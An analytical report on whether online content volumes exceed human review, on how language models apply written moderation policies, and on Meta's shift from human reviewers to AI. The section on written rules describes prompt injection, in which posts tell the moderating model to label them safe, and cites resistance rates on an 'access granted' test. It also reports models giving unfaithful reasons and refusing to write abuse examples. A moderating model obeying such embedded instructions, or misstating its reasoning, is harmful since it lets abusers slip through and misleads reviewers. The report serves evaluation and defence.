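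The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it taken down, counts images and videos that its own analysts have assessed, so its figures are less affected by false alarms from companies' scanners. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Subtracting the videos suggests that still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600. They then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

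These numbers are alarming because of what the images show and how quickly the videos arrived, but people can review this much material. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that its staff assessed 451,210 reports that year and added 317,101 new images and videos to their list of hashes. AI-generated items would make up about 2.5% of those additions even if every one went onto the list. IWF can only count what it finds, so the true amount is higher by an unknown factor.

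The chatbot Grok better supports the argument that the volume is beyond human review. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account to undress or sexualise real women and children in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand.

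The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. With AI assistance, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives about 3 million, a higher figure partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes could widen it. Both figures are outside estimates.

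Even so, people could have reviewed these images. At a minute each, 4.6 million images in 11 days would take about 1,160 reviewers on duty, fewer than half the moderators that X declared in 2023. But Grok published each image within a conversation, with no pause for review. X could also restrict the tool that made the images, which required no reviewers. It did so on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, although people could reportedly still use the separate Grok app to undress people in photographs. By October 2026 the British regulator Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

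### Number, speed, length and patterns

"Too much to review" can mean at least four things, and hiring more reviewers solves only some of them.

When the difficulty is the number of items, doubling the staff doubles how many people can review. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, and checking each removal for a minute would take about 1,200 reviewers. Meta removed 92% of the ads before anyone reported them, and the remaining ads, nearly 13 million, only after a report.

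With enough reviewers, a platform can clear its queue, but posts will still spread before reviewers make a decision unless the platform holds them back. X promised Ofcom that it would review user reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and it met that target in its first quarterly data. At the estimated rate of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, Grok would have posted about 2,100 of them in 24 hours. Even with fast review, Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal content after reviewing it.

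The calculations above assume that each item takes a minute to review, which may be enough for a photograph but not for an hour-long video or a long chat. If each record takes an hour to read, a reviewer gets through six a day, and 10,000 records a day would need about 1,670 reviewers. Records of what AI agents do can be very long, so review time limits the monitoring of AI more than the moderation of posts.

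**Patterns across accounts.** Some abuse looks harmless when each account is reviewed alone. In 2025 Meta took down 10.9 million accounts that it linked to scam centres, mostly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. A reviewer looking at one of those accounts might see only a new profile and a friendly message. Comparing every account with every other would involve about 59 trillion pairs, too many for people to check. Software can group accounts by shared features, and investigators can then examine the groups.

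Meta's investigators also described an Iranian influence network with two layers, in which fake political scientists wrote posts and other accounts spread them. Looking at either layer alone reveals little. Investigating who is behind the content can also shrink a problem to a size that people can handle. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for apps that make fake nude images, and it sent legal letters to 46 companies that had advertised such apps. Acting against the advertisers may do more than reviewing each new ad.

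### The harm of the work

These headcounts all assume that a person can review for six hours a day, which may be too much to ask of anyone reviewing the worst material. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, and its analysts view an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies use.

Sparing people from viewing this material is a stronger reason to automate its review than volume is. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Hash matching reduces how often people have to view the same files again. More than half of the images companies submitted in 2025, and nearly three-quarters of the videos, were duplicates.

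The number of viewings is a poor measure of the injury they cause. To set a safe limit, companies would need to follow reviewers' health during and after the job, record how long each person spent on which kinds of material, and let outside researchers publish the results. If people could safely review for only two hours a day, the first calculation would require 28,500 reviewers instead of 9,500.

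### What people can still review

People can handle many of the cases where a mistake would be most serious, because there are few enough of them. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 urgent reports to the police in 2025, or 145 a day. The EU also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities have recognised as experts in illegal content. The eight platforms reported fewer than 3,500 actions following such notices in six months, about 19 a day. Snapchat already has people review every notice from a trusted flagger.

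Ordinary users' reports of illegal content are manageable too. These notices led to between 1.2 million and 3 million actions in the half-year. The lower figure takes the platforms' reports at face value, and the higher figure uses the larger of their two conflicting counts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 170 to 450 reviewers on duty across all eight platforms. This estimate excludes notices that led to no action, and there may be many of those.

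The volume is beyond human review for the first look at everything, for decisions that must come within seconds and for finding links among millions of accounts. That doesn't justify leaving people out of the serious decisions that follow. It is harder to say whether people could also check every routine flag, because that depends on figures that platforms mostly don't publish: how many flags software raises, including those that lead to nothing, how long a person needs to check each kind of item in each language, and how many people see a post before anyone acts on it.

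The EU could get some of this by changing the records it already collects. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of full, partial and no automation, a separate marker for AI-generated content, and automatic checks on transparency reports before platforms publish them. A field showing whether a person had looked at the item before the decision would help even more.

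## How language models apply written rules to content

A language model can take a platform's written rule as input, together with a post, and give a reason for its answer. An ordinary classifier is instead trained on posts that people have already labelled under the rule. With a language model, a platform can change what is enforced by editing the rule's wording, though it still has to check that the model applies the new wording as intended.

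### From a rule to a decision

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to do this with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and run. The process is roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the policy as instructions, definitions, criteria and examples.
2. Software sends the model the policy and one item to judge.
3. The model works through the policy, then returns a label, the number of the rule that applies, a confidence level and a short reason.
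4. Separate software uses the label and the confidence to remove the item, send it to a reviewer or leave it alone.

Suppose a forum writes this policy on threats:

- **Instruction:** Decide whether the post threatens violence. Return a rule number, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason.
- **Definition:** A threat is a statement that someone will physically harm a person.
- **Criteria:** T1, a threat that a reasonable reader would take seriously (remove). T0, a joke, lyric, quotation or obvious exaggeration (allow). T2, wording that could be either (send to a person).
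- **Examples:** "I know where you park. See you tomorrow." (T1) "Mum will kill me if I'm late." (T0)

One user writes to another, "Spoil the finale and I'll break your legs", with a laughing emoji. If the model receives only this post, it might return T2 with medium confidence, because the post describes violence but the provocation is trivial. If the software also sends the thread, and it shows that the other user replied "worth it", T0 is more likely. If the thread shows that the writer posted the other user's home address an hour earlier, T1 is the better answer. The post is identical in all three cases, so even a better model couldn't tell them apart without the thread.

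Many models also give a score between 0 and 1. The forum might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.40 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest. A post that scores 0.62 would then go to a reviewer, but with a removal threshold of 0.60 it would be removed without review. To choose the thresholds, developers can test the model on labelled posts that it didn't train on, as *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a new safety model, does. A confidence level such as "high" is only a word the model has written, so the forum also has to test how often judgements labelled "high" are right.

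The policy can also include a rule for unclear cases. OpenAI's sample spam policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level when in doubt, which favours leaving posts up. OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to provide a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review.

The guide says that gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 work best. Accuracy also falls slightly as developers add more policies to the same prompt. A platform with twenty policies can accept that loss or call the model separately up to twenty times for each post.

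### Why handing over the rules isn't enough

When people label thousands of posts to train a classifier, some of their mistakes average out. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, points out that this doesn't happen when the policy is written in a prompt, where one ambiguous sentence can affect every decision the model makes. The paper also cites studies in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points or altering capital letters, affected how well models did on various tasks. A platform can measure this by running the same labelled posts through several versions of the prompt and counting how many answers change.

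Users can also put instructions to the model in their posts, such as telling it to label the post as safe, which is called prompt injection. In OpenAI's setup, the policy goes in the system message and the post in the user message, so the model is supposed to give the policy priority. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a test in which a user tries to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, and both did worse than the general models OpenAI built them from. The rates may not apply to moderation because the test used a chat, but moderation models do read posts by people with a motive to fool them.

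Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, make a broader objection:

1. Prompts don't control a model reliably, partly because the model's developer has set higher-priority instructions that a platform can't override.
2. Moderators learn where a rule fails by applying it and arguing over hard cases.
3. If a model applies the rule, the community loses that expertise, and may start rewriting its rules to suit the model.
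4. A model can't take responsibility for a decision.
5. Therefore models should only assist or supplement human decisions.

The points about expertise are probably the strongest, especially for volunteer-run forums, although the paper doesn't measure the loss. The point about responsibility is weaker, because older classifiers can't take responsibility either, and the company that uses them can still be held to account. The technical point is a good reason to test prompts, but it doesn't show that a tested prompt is worse than a hurried moderator.

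### Small models trained for safety work

A platform can give its policy to a general model, such as the ones behind chatbots, or use a smaller model trained specifically to judge content. Later models of the smaller kind followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. Llama Guard reads a message and a list of hazards, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories that apply. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 1.19 million examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety models.

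These models differ in how far a platform can change the rules. OpenAI describes Llama Guard as having a fixed list of hazards, and *TRACE* also records it as not accepting custom categories. But Kath, Badhe and colleagues at Google (2026) say in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, that administrators can put a new policy in Llama Guard's prompt. Both accounts may be right, since a model can accept a new list and still apply the one from its training more accurately. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow whatever policy it receives, and *UniGuard* (2026) names two smaller models, PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, trained to detect policy violations.

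The best independent comparison is by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, who tested 33 systems and sell none of them. For one of their tests, they collected 1,100 harmful requests to chatbots and 300 harmless ones. These are some of the results, with detection meaning recall:

| Model | Type | Detection | False positive rate | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
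| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Safety | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (strict) | Safety | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Safety | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.08 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safety | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | General | 61.9% | 0.2% | 1.80 | $0.04 |
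| ShieldGemma 2B | Safety | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The best small models match the best general ones here and are faster. Safety training also seems to help a given model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from gpt-oss-20b, and the safeguard model's detection rate is 27 points higher. The comparison is a little rough, because Waibl and colleagues left out the requests to which gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer, about a fifth of the total.

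But the test is easier than moderation because Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline items, such as jokes that resemble threats. Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the "strict" setting they chose counts "controversial" as harmful. Counting it as harmless lowers the 8B model's detection rate from 94.9% to 82.3%. Strict mode added no false alarms on plainly harmless requests, but it could add many on ambiguous ones.

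The false positive rates are also less impressive than they look, because a system that wrongly flags none of 300 harmless requests could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%. At that rate, and with the 0.1% base rate from the earlier example, about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by having it judge each text under several policies at once, counting a text as correct only if every answer was right. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model, and 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy.

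On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform with a stable rule and plenty of examples may therefore not need a model that reads the policy.

### Cheap filters first

Running a large model on every post is expensive, so companies often use a cascade, in which a small model checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a larger one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's own cascade, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner judges it against a detailed policy. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs after the user has received the answer, which avoids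 a delay but prevents the company from intervening sooner. Even with the cascade, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

The measurements from *BELLS-O* allow an estimate of a cascade's cost. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 short posts. The smallest Qwen3Guard model examines all of them and passes 5% to GPT-5.2, which leaves 1,000 for people to check. A reviewer takes a minute per post and costs $20 an hour. The 5%, the 1,000 and the reviewer's cost are assumptions.

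| Stage | Posts | Cost per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, in batches | 1,000,000 | $0.0008 | $0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50,000 | $0.49 | $25 |
| Human reviewer | 1,000 | $333 | $333 |

The two models together cost about $25, compared with $493 for running GPT-5.2 on everything and $333,000 for paying people to review everything. In the cascade, human reviewers account for over 90% of the cost, so a platform would save more by sending them fewer false alarms than by finding a cheaper model.

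People post 2.2 billion pieces of content a day on Facebook and Instagram. Checking them all would cost about $1.1 million a day with GPT-5.2 alone and about $56,000 with the two-model cascade. These estimates are low because many posts contain images or video, and because Waibl and colleagues gave the general models only a minimal prompt. Including a detailed policy with every post would cost more. The cost of the first stage also depends on keeping the hardware busy. Its small model cost $0.13 per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, about 160 times as much as when the hardware was kept busy.

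The savings come with missed violations. GPT-5.2 never receives the posts that the filter wrongly passes as safe, so the cascade can't find more violations than the filter does. At the detection rates in the test, the cascade would find between 82% and 89.5% of violations, depending on how many of the same ones both models miss. This is why OpenAI tunes its first-stage classifiers for high recall, even though they then send more harmless content to the second stage.

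On this test, the small filter alone detected 92.7%, so better detection isn't a reason to add the second model. A large model is useful in a cascade mainly for what the test leaves out, such as jokes that resemble threats and rules specific to one platform. Platforms need to measure its accuracy on the posts the filter sends it, which are harder than average.

### Models that label data for other models

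Developers can also use a large model to train a small one. The large model labels thousands of posts under the new rule, and people check a sample of the labels. Developers then use the labelled posts to train a small classifier, which examines live traffic so that the large model doesn't have to process the millions of posts that follow.

Many safety models were trained this way. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, notes that GPT-4 labelled some of the examples used to train the safety model WildGuard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes using Llama Guard 3 to train classifiers small enough for ordinary processors. Most current safety models need graphics chips to answer quickly. But *Opir* (2026), which presents a family of efficient classifiers, says that two earlier very small models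 gave up some coverage and accuracy.

This is the main reason a platform can enforce a new rule sooner. Suppose a classifier needs 10,000 labelled posts. If three people each spend a minute on every post, that is 500 hours of work, or more than eight working days for a team of ten labelling six hours a day. The platform also has to train the team and settle their disagreements. At the speed and price in *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.2 could label the same posts in about three hours for $5. One person could then check 500 of the labels in a day and a half.

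Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, described a similar change in a speech in Paris. Google aimed to build and train a model for a specific kind of abuse in days instead of weeks or months. A language model could generate thousands of variations of an event from one analyst's observation, and Google could use them to train its classifiers. Her examples were counterfeit goods and Russian disinformation narratives after the invasion of Ukraine.

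But she was describing prototypes that Google was still testing for accuracy, and she gave no figures for how well they worked. The days also cover only building the model. People still have to notice the abuse and agree on a rule, and Neumann and colleagues point out that writing and testing a prompt takes time too.

### Over-flagging, under-flagging and politics

The Google survey divides the work of abuse detection into four stages, and describes a role for language models in each:

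| Stage | What language models do |
|---|---|
| Labelling | Label posts and generate examples to train classifiers |
| Detection | Judge live content, mainly the ambiguous cases |
| Review and appeals | Summarise evidence, draft explanations and take users' objections |
| Auditing | Test the system for bias, weaknesses and changes over time |

Mistakes in labelling can spread to all the later stages. Kath and colleagues report that whether a model labels too much or too little content as abusive depends on how developers trained it. Models that learned mainly from worked examples of tasks, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little, perhaps because most of their training examples were harmless. Models also trained on human ratings of their answers, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, labelled too much, perhaps because that training rewarded caution. A classifier trained on labels from either kind of model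 could err in the same direction.

All of these models are several years old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. Systems still differ widely in their errors, though. In *BELLS-O*, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the harmless requests but missed 35% of the harmful ones, while Lakera Guard, a commercial safety product, missed 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. A platform therefore has to measure both kinds of error for the model it uses.

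The evidence on politics comes from a study of media bias in which three language models labelled news text by majority vote. Classifiers trained on the resulting 48,330 labels did better than the models that had supplied them, and about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. But the models' labels reflected their distinct political leanings. Judging whether an article is biased is different from judging whether a post is abusive, so this is only indirect evidence about moderation. It is still a good reason to test for political leanings, for example by swapping the names of two parties in a post and seeing whether the label changes.

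Voting doesn't correct errors that the models share, just as an AI auditor can miss errors when it has the same blind spots as the moderator. If three models each misjudge 20% of posts, the majority misjudges roughly 10% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they all misjudge the same posts.

Models can also distort the examples they write. Kath and colleagues cite cases where models refused to produce some kinds of abuse, or left out the offensive words when explaining why a post was harmful. A classifier trained on such text would be unlikely to learn what real abuse looks like. People need to check the generated examples against real posts before training on them.

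### Explanations, appeals and audits

Suppose the forum removes the joke about the finale, and its author appeals. A language model could collect his explanation, find the rest of the thread and summarise it for a reviewer. This could save a lot of time, but if the summary omits the friend's "worth it", the reviewer may well uphold the removal.

The model's stated reason can mislead the reviewer too. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models gave plausible reasons that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. They also cite work in which fluent explanations led people to accept more mistakes. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given. Kath and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a counter-explanation alongside the model's own. Seeing the original thread first is a further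 safeguard, because reviewers can form a view before reading either explanation.

Audits have to continue after launch, since companies sometimes update models without announcing it. One study in the survey found that scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for rating toxic comments, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models it was used to compare. A platform can detect such shifts by rerunning a fixed set of labelled posts after every change to the model or the prompt.

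Language models can write new test posts for these audits, but the choice of model can affect the result. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their benchmark, a small model from the French company Mistral led by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. They had used another Mistral model to write some of the test items. After a different model paraphrased those items, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

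## Whether models moderate as accurately as people

Meta says that its language models already make fewer moderation mistakes than its human reviewers, and it is using them to replace much of the reviewers' work. This may be true on average, but the company hasn't explained how it counts mistakes, and accuracy could still vary widely between languages and kinds of content. Its critics have collected many apparent errors but can't show how common they are.

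### Meta's early tests

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, which Bloomberg Government says include firms such as Accenture. Meta gave several results from early tests:

| Result | What a reader would need to know to judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation found as review teams found, with a rate of mistakes over 60% lower | Whether the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts, and what the rate is a share of |
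| 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts the AI missed, and how many harmless messages or accounts it blocked |
| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | How many fake accounts remained, and how many real ones the AI removed |
| 7% fewer views of ads with scams or other serious violations | How many legitimate ads the AI removed |

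Most of these results show that AI found things people hadn't, not that it judged them better. Reviewers can only catch scams that someone sends them. In one test, the AI stopped an account takeover after it linked a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A reviewer would see each of these as harmless on its own. Linking them is an advantage of software, but a reviewer who saw all three records together might have reached the same conclusion.

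The solicitation result is closer to a comparison of accuracy, but a 60% lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean 60% fewer errors. If reviewers made 1,000 removals and 200 were wrong, their error rate would be 20%. A model that found twice as many real violations and had an 8% error rate would make about 139 wrong removals. Its error rate would be 60% lower, but it would make only about 30% fewer wrong removals.

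### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

In Meta's tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from June. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta's narrower claim from a year earlier, that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas".

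The new claim has at least three possible meanings. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They find 800 of the violations, miss 200 and wrongly remove 200 harmless posts. A model that finds 10% more violations finds 880. How many harmless posts it removes depends on which mistakes fell by 13%:

| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
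| Human reviewers | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Model, if "mistakes" means wrong removals | 880 | 120 | 174 |
| Model, if it means the share of removals that are wrong | 880 | 120 | 185 |
| Model, if it means misses and wrong removals together | 880 | 120 | 228 |

In the last row, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes in total than the reviewers but removes 14% more harmless posts. Meta's phrase "fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" probably refers to wrong removals, but is vague enough to fit any of the three.

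Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, points out that the figures come from internal tests with no independent verification. It found no description of how Meta ran the tests, what counted as a mistake or which languages they covered. Meta does say it compares each model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", and deploys a model only when it consistently does better than current methods. But Meta doesn't say how many posts it compares or what happens when those reviewers disagree.

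It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, another summary of the Financial Times report. In November, Meta gave the same figures, 13% and 10%, as the results of its "latest tests". Either the new model matched the old one exactly or the figures come from a single round of testing.

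### How fast Meta is replacing reviewers

Language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review by the time of the Financial Times report, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder says the models reached half in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's March 2026 announcement describing the systems as experimental.

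The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better moderation. Some insiders thought the rollout was too fast. They said the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models worked, which Meta also disputed.

Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology had done better than its existing systems in every test. If it has kept that promise, it should have test results for each area where models have taken over. Publishing them would answer many of the insiders' complaints.

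A Reuters investigation in August gives some reason for caution about Meta's expectations of AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% under a plan called Project OT, but dropped the most aggressive part when the technology fell short. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* also mentions a backlash from employees. The plan covered work across the company, so its failure isn't direct evidence about moderation, but it shows that Meta's leaders planned large cuts before they knew whether AI could do the work.

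### Under 0.1% of everything

Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 200 million.

Precision is the share of *removals* that are correct. Meta presents the 0.1% as data on "global enforcement precision", but it compares wrong removals with everything people posted, including billions of harmless posts such as birthday greetings. A program that deleted one post in every thousand at random would also wrongly remove less than 0.1% of all content, although nearly all of its removals would be mistakes.

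To get from the 0.1% to precision, one also needs the number of removals:

| Removals in the quarter | Wrong removals, at the upper limit | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 million | 200 million | 50% |
| 600 million | 200 million | 67% |
| 2 billion | 200 million | 90% |

Facebook and Instagram filed about 119 million statements of reasons per quarter in the EU's database in the second half of 2025, some of them for lesser restrictions than removal. If Meta took five times as many actions worldwide, which is only a guess, the total would be about 600 million per quarter, and up to a third of them could be wrong without exceeding Meta's upper limit of 0.1%. The real share may be much lower.

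Changes in Meta's error rate are more informative than the rate itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported continued progress in reducing mistakes. The rate held steady in the following quarter, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. At the upper limit of 200 million wrong removals a quarter, Meta would normally make about 2.2 million a day, and each day of the bug would have added at least as many again. A careless reviewer might wrongly remove a few hundred posts in a day, so even if software makes fewer mistakes than people on most days, a single fault in it can do much more damage.

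### Who decides the right answer

To count mistakes, Meta needs to know the right answer for each post, and it gets those answers from people, who also disagree.

Meta says that changes to reviewer training and workflow in late 2025 raised its estimate of adult nudity on Instagram by about half. If the content didn't change and the new labels are right, reviewers had previously been passing about a third of the nudity as harmless. A model tested against the earlier labels would then have been marked wrong for flagging that nudity.

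Agreement rates can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts and each marks 50 as violations, but only 25 posts are on both lists. They agree on 95% of the posts because both leave most of them up, but each supports only half of the other's removals. If one reviewer's decisions counted as the right answers, the other's precision and recall would both be 50%.

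Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two reviewers who each picked 50 posts at random would agree on 90.5% of the 1,000, so the kappa in this example is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47. A comparison between a model and human reviewers should also report the kappa between the reviewers. If experts often disagree about a type of post, a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

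Sometimes the disagreement comes from the written rules. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) points out that one of Meta's public pages gives five strikes as the threshold at which users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days, while another gives ten. Neither a person nor a model could use those pages to work out the right penalty for a user with seven strikes.

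### Learning from past decisions

Heise reports that Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. A model trained this way can moderate better than those reviewers, but it can also amplify their mistakes.

Suppose some reviewers mistake a harmless phrase for a threat. If three in ten would remove it, a model that learns the most common decision will leave it up every time. The model avoids the reviewers' random errors and does better than most individual reviewers would over a long day. But if six in ten would remove the phrase, the model will remove it every time, raising the error rate from 60% to 100%.

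A test could miss this entirely. Suppose Meta tests the model on 1,000 posts with that phrase and takes the majority view of similar reviewers as the right answer:

| | Score in the test | Posts judged correctly in fact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average reviewer | 60% | 40% |
| Model | 100% | 0% |

The model would appear to make far fewer mistakes than people on the posts where it actually performs worse than they do. Meta reduces this risk by using its most experienced reviewers, provided they know the phrase. Using them doesn't help much if they share the misunderstanding, or if the model was also trained on their past decisions.

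Decisions on appeal are better training material than first decisions in one respect, because someone has usually looked at the post again. But they leave out users who never appealed, harmful posts that nobody removed, and appeals that the company ignored. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study by the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals to Meta on behalf of users, and nearly half got no response. If the original decisions in those unanswered cases were wrong, Meta produced no corrected decisions for a model to learn from.

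The study covered 3,520 cases that users sent to 7amleh between 2021 and 2025, and found an identifiable policy violation in only 32.5% of them. People who believe Meta has wronged them are much more likely to contact 7amleh, so this figure doesn't measure the precision of Meta's moderation of Palestinian content as a whole. It also depends on 7amleh's reading of the rules. Where Meta gave a reason, it cited its policy on dangerous organisations in 57.2% of cases, and in 71.1% of those that involved journalists. A plausible explanation is that reviewers or classifiers often treated reporting about a banned group as support for it. Most of these decisions predate the new programme, so they don't show how well Meta's current models handle Arabic, but they are a reason to check what those models were trained on.

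### Languages

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It also says the systems understand regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. But it gives no scores by language, so users can't tell how often the systems judge posts in their language correctly.

The 13% average reduction in errors could hide a serious problem. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of the test posts in every language, while the model misjudges 8% in widely spoken languages, which make up 90% of the test, and 15% in the rest. The model's average error rate would be 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers', but speakers of the less common languages would see 50% more mistakes than they did with the reviewers.

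Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). One said that mistakes were bound to happen when the company was trying to "gut all human reviewers". They also described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, but Infobae reports that some have half or a third.

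Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, pointed out that users can appeal, and called claims that it enforces its rules according to politics or advocacy "baseless". Both sides could be right about accuracy, because the employees may see the languages and hard cases in which the models do badly, while Meta's average may mostly reflect easier posts. The employees spoke anonymously and work at a company that is cutting jobs, but they are among the few people who can see the models' decisions.

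Human moderators aren't necessarily accurate in every language either. Meta has said it was working to send Arabic posts to reviewers who understand the relevant dialect, which suggests that some had gone to reviewers who didn't. For a language with no trained reviewers, even a mediocre model could be an improvement. Models should be compared with the moderation that speakers of a language actually receive, as well as with the best that Meta could provide.

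### Counting complaints

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae, relying on other outlets' accounts of the group's report, attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while some press reports attribute all 657 to Meta. The lower number fits better with 657 being the total for all platforms. Meta's platforms had 210 incidents in all of 2025, so 514 in six months would be nearly five times the monthly rate.

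The increase is worth investigating, but it can't show that Meta's models are making more mistakes. More people may have heard of the group, or it may have searched harder for cases. Similarly, 7amleh's *Quarterly Report* (2026) gives monthly counts of 306 in April, 307 in May and 114 in June, and says that a decrease may reflect changes in reporting rather than fewer violations. Repro Uncensored's totals also vary with what they cover. CIVICUS Lens' *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026) puts its total at thousands of cases in over 50 countries, presumably since it began.

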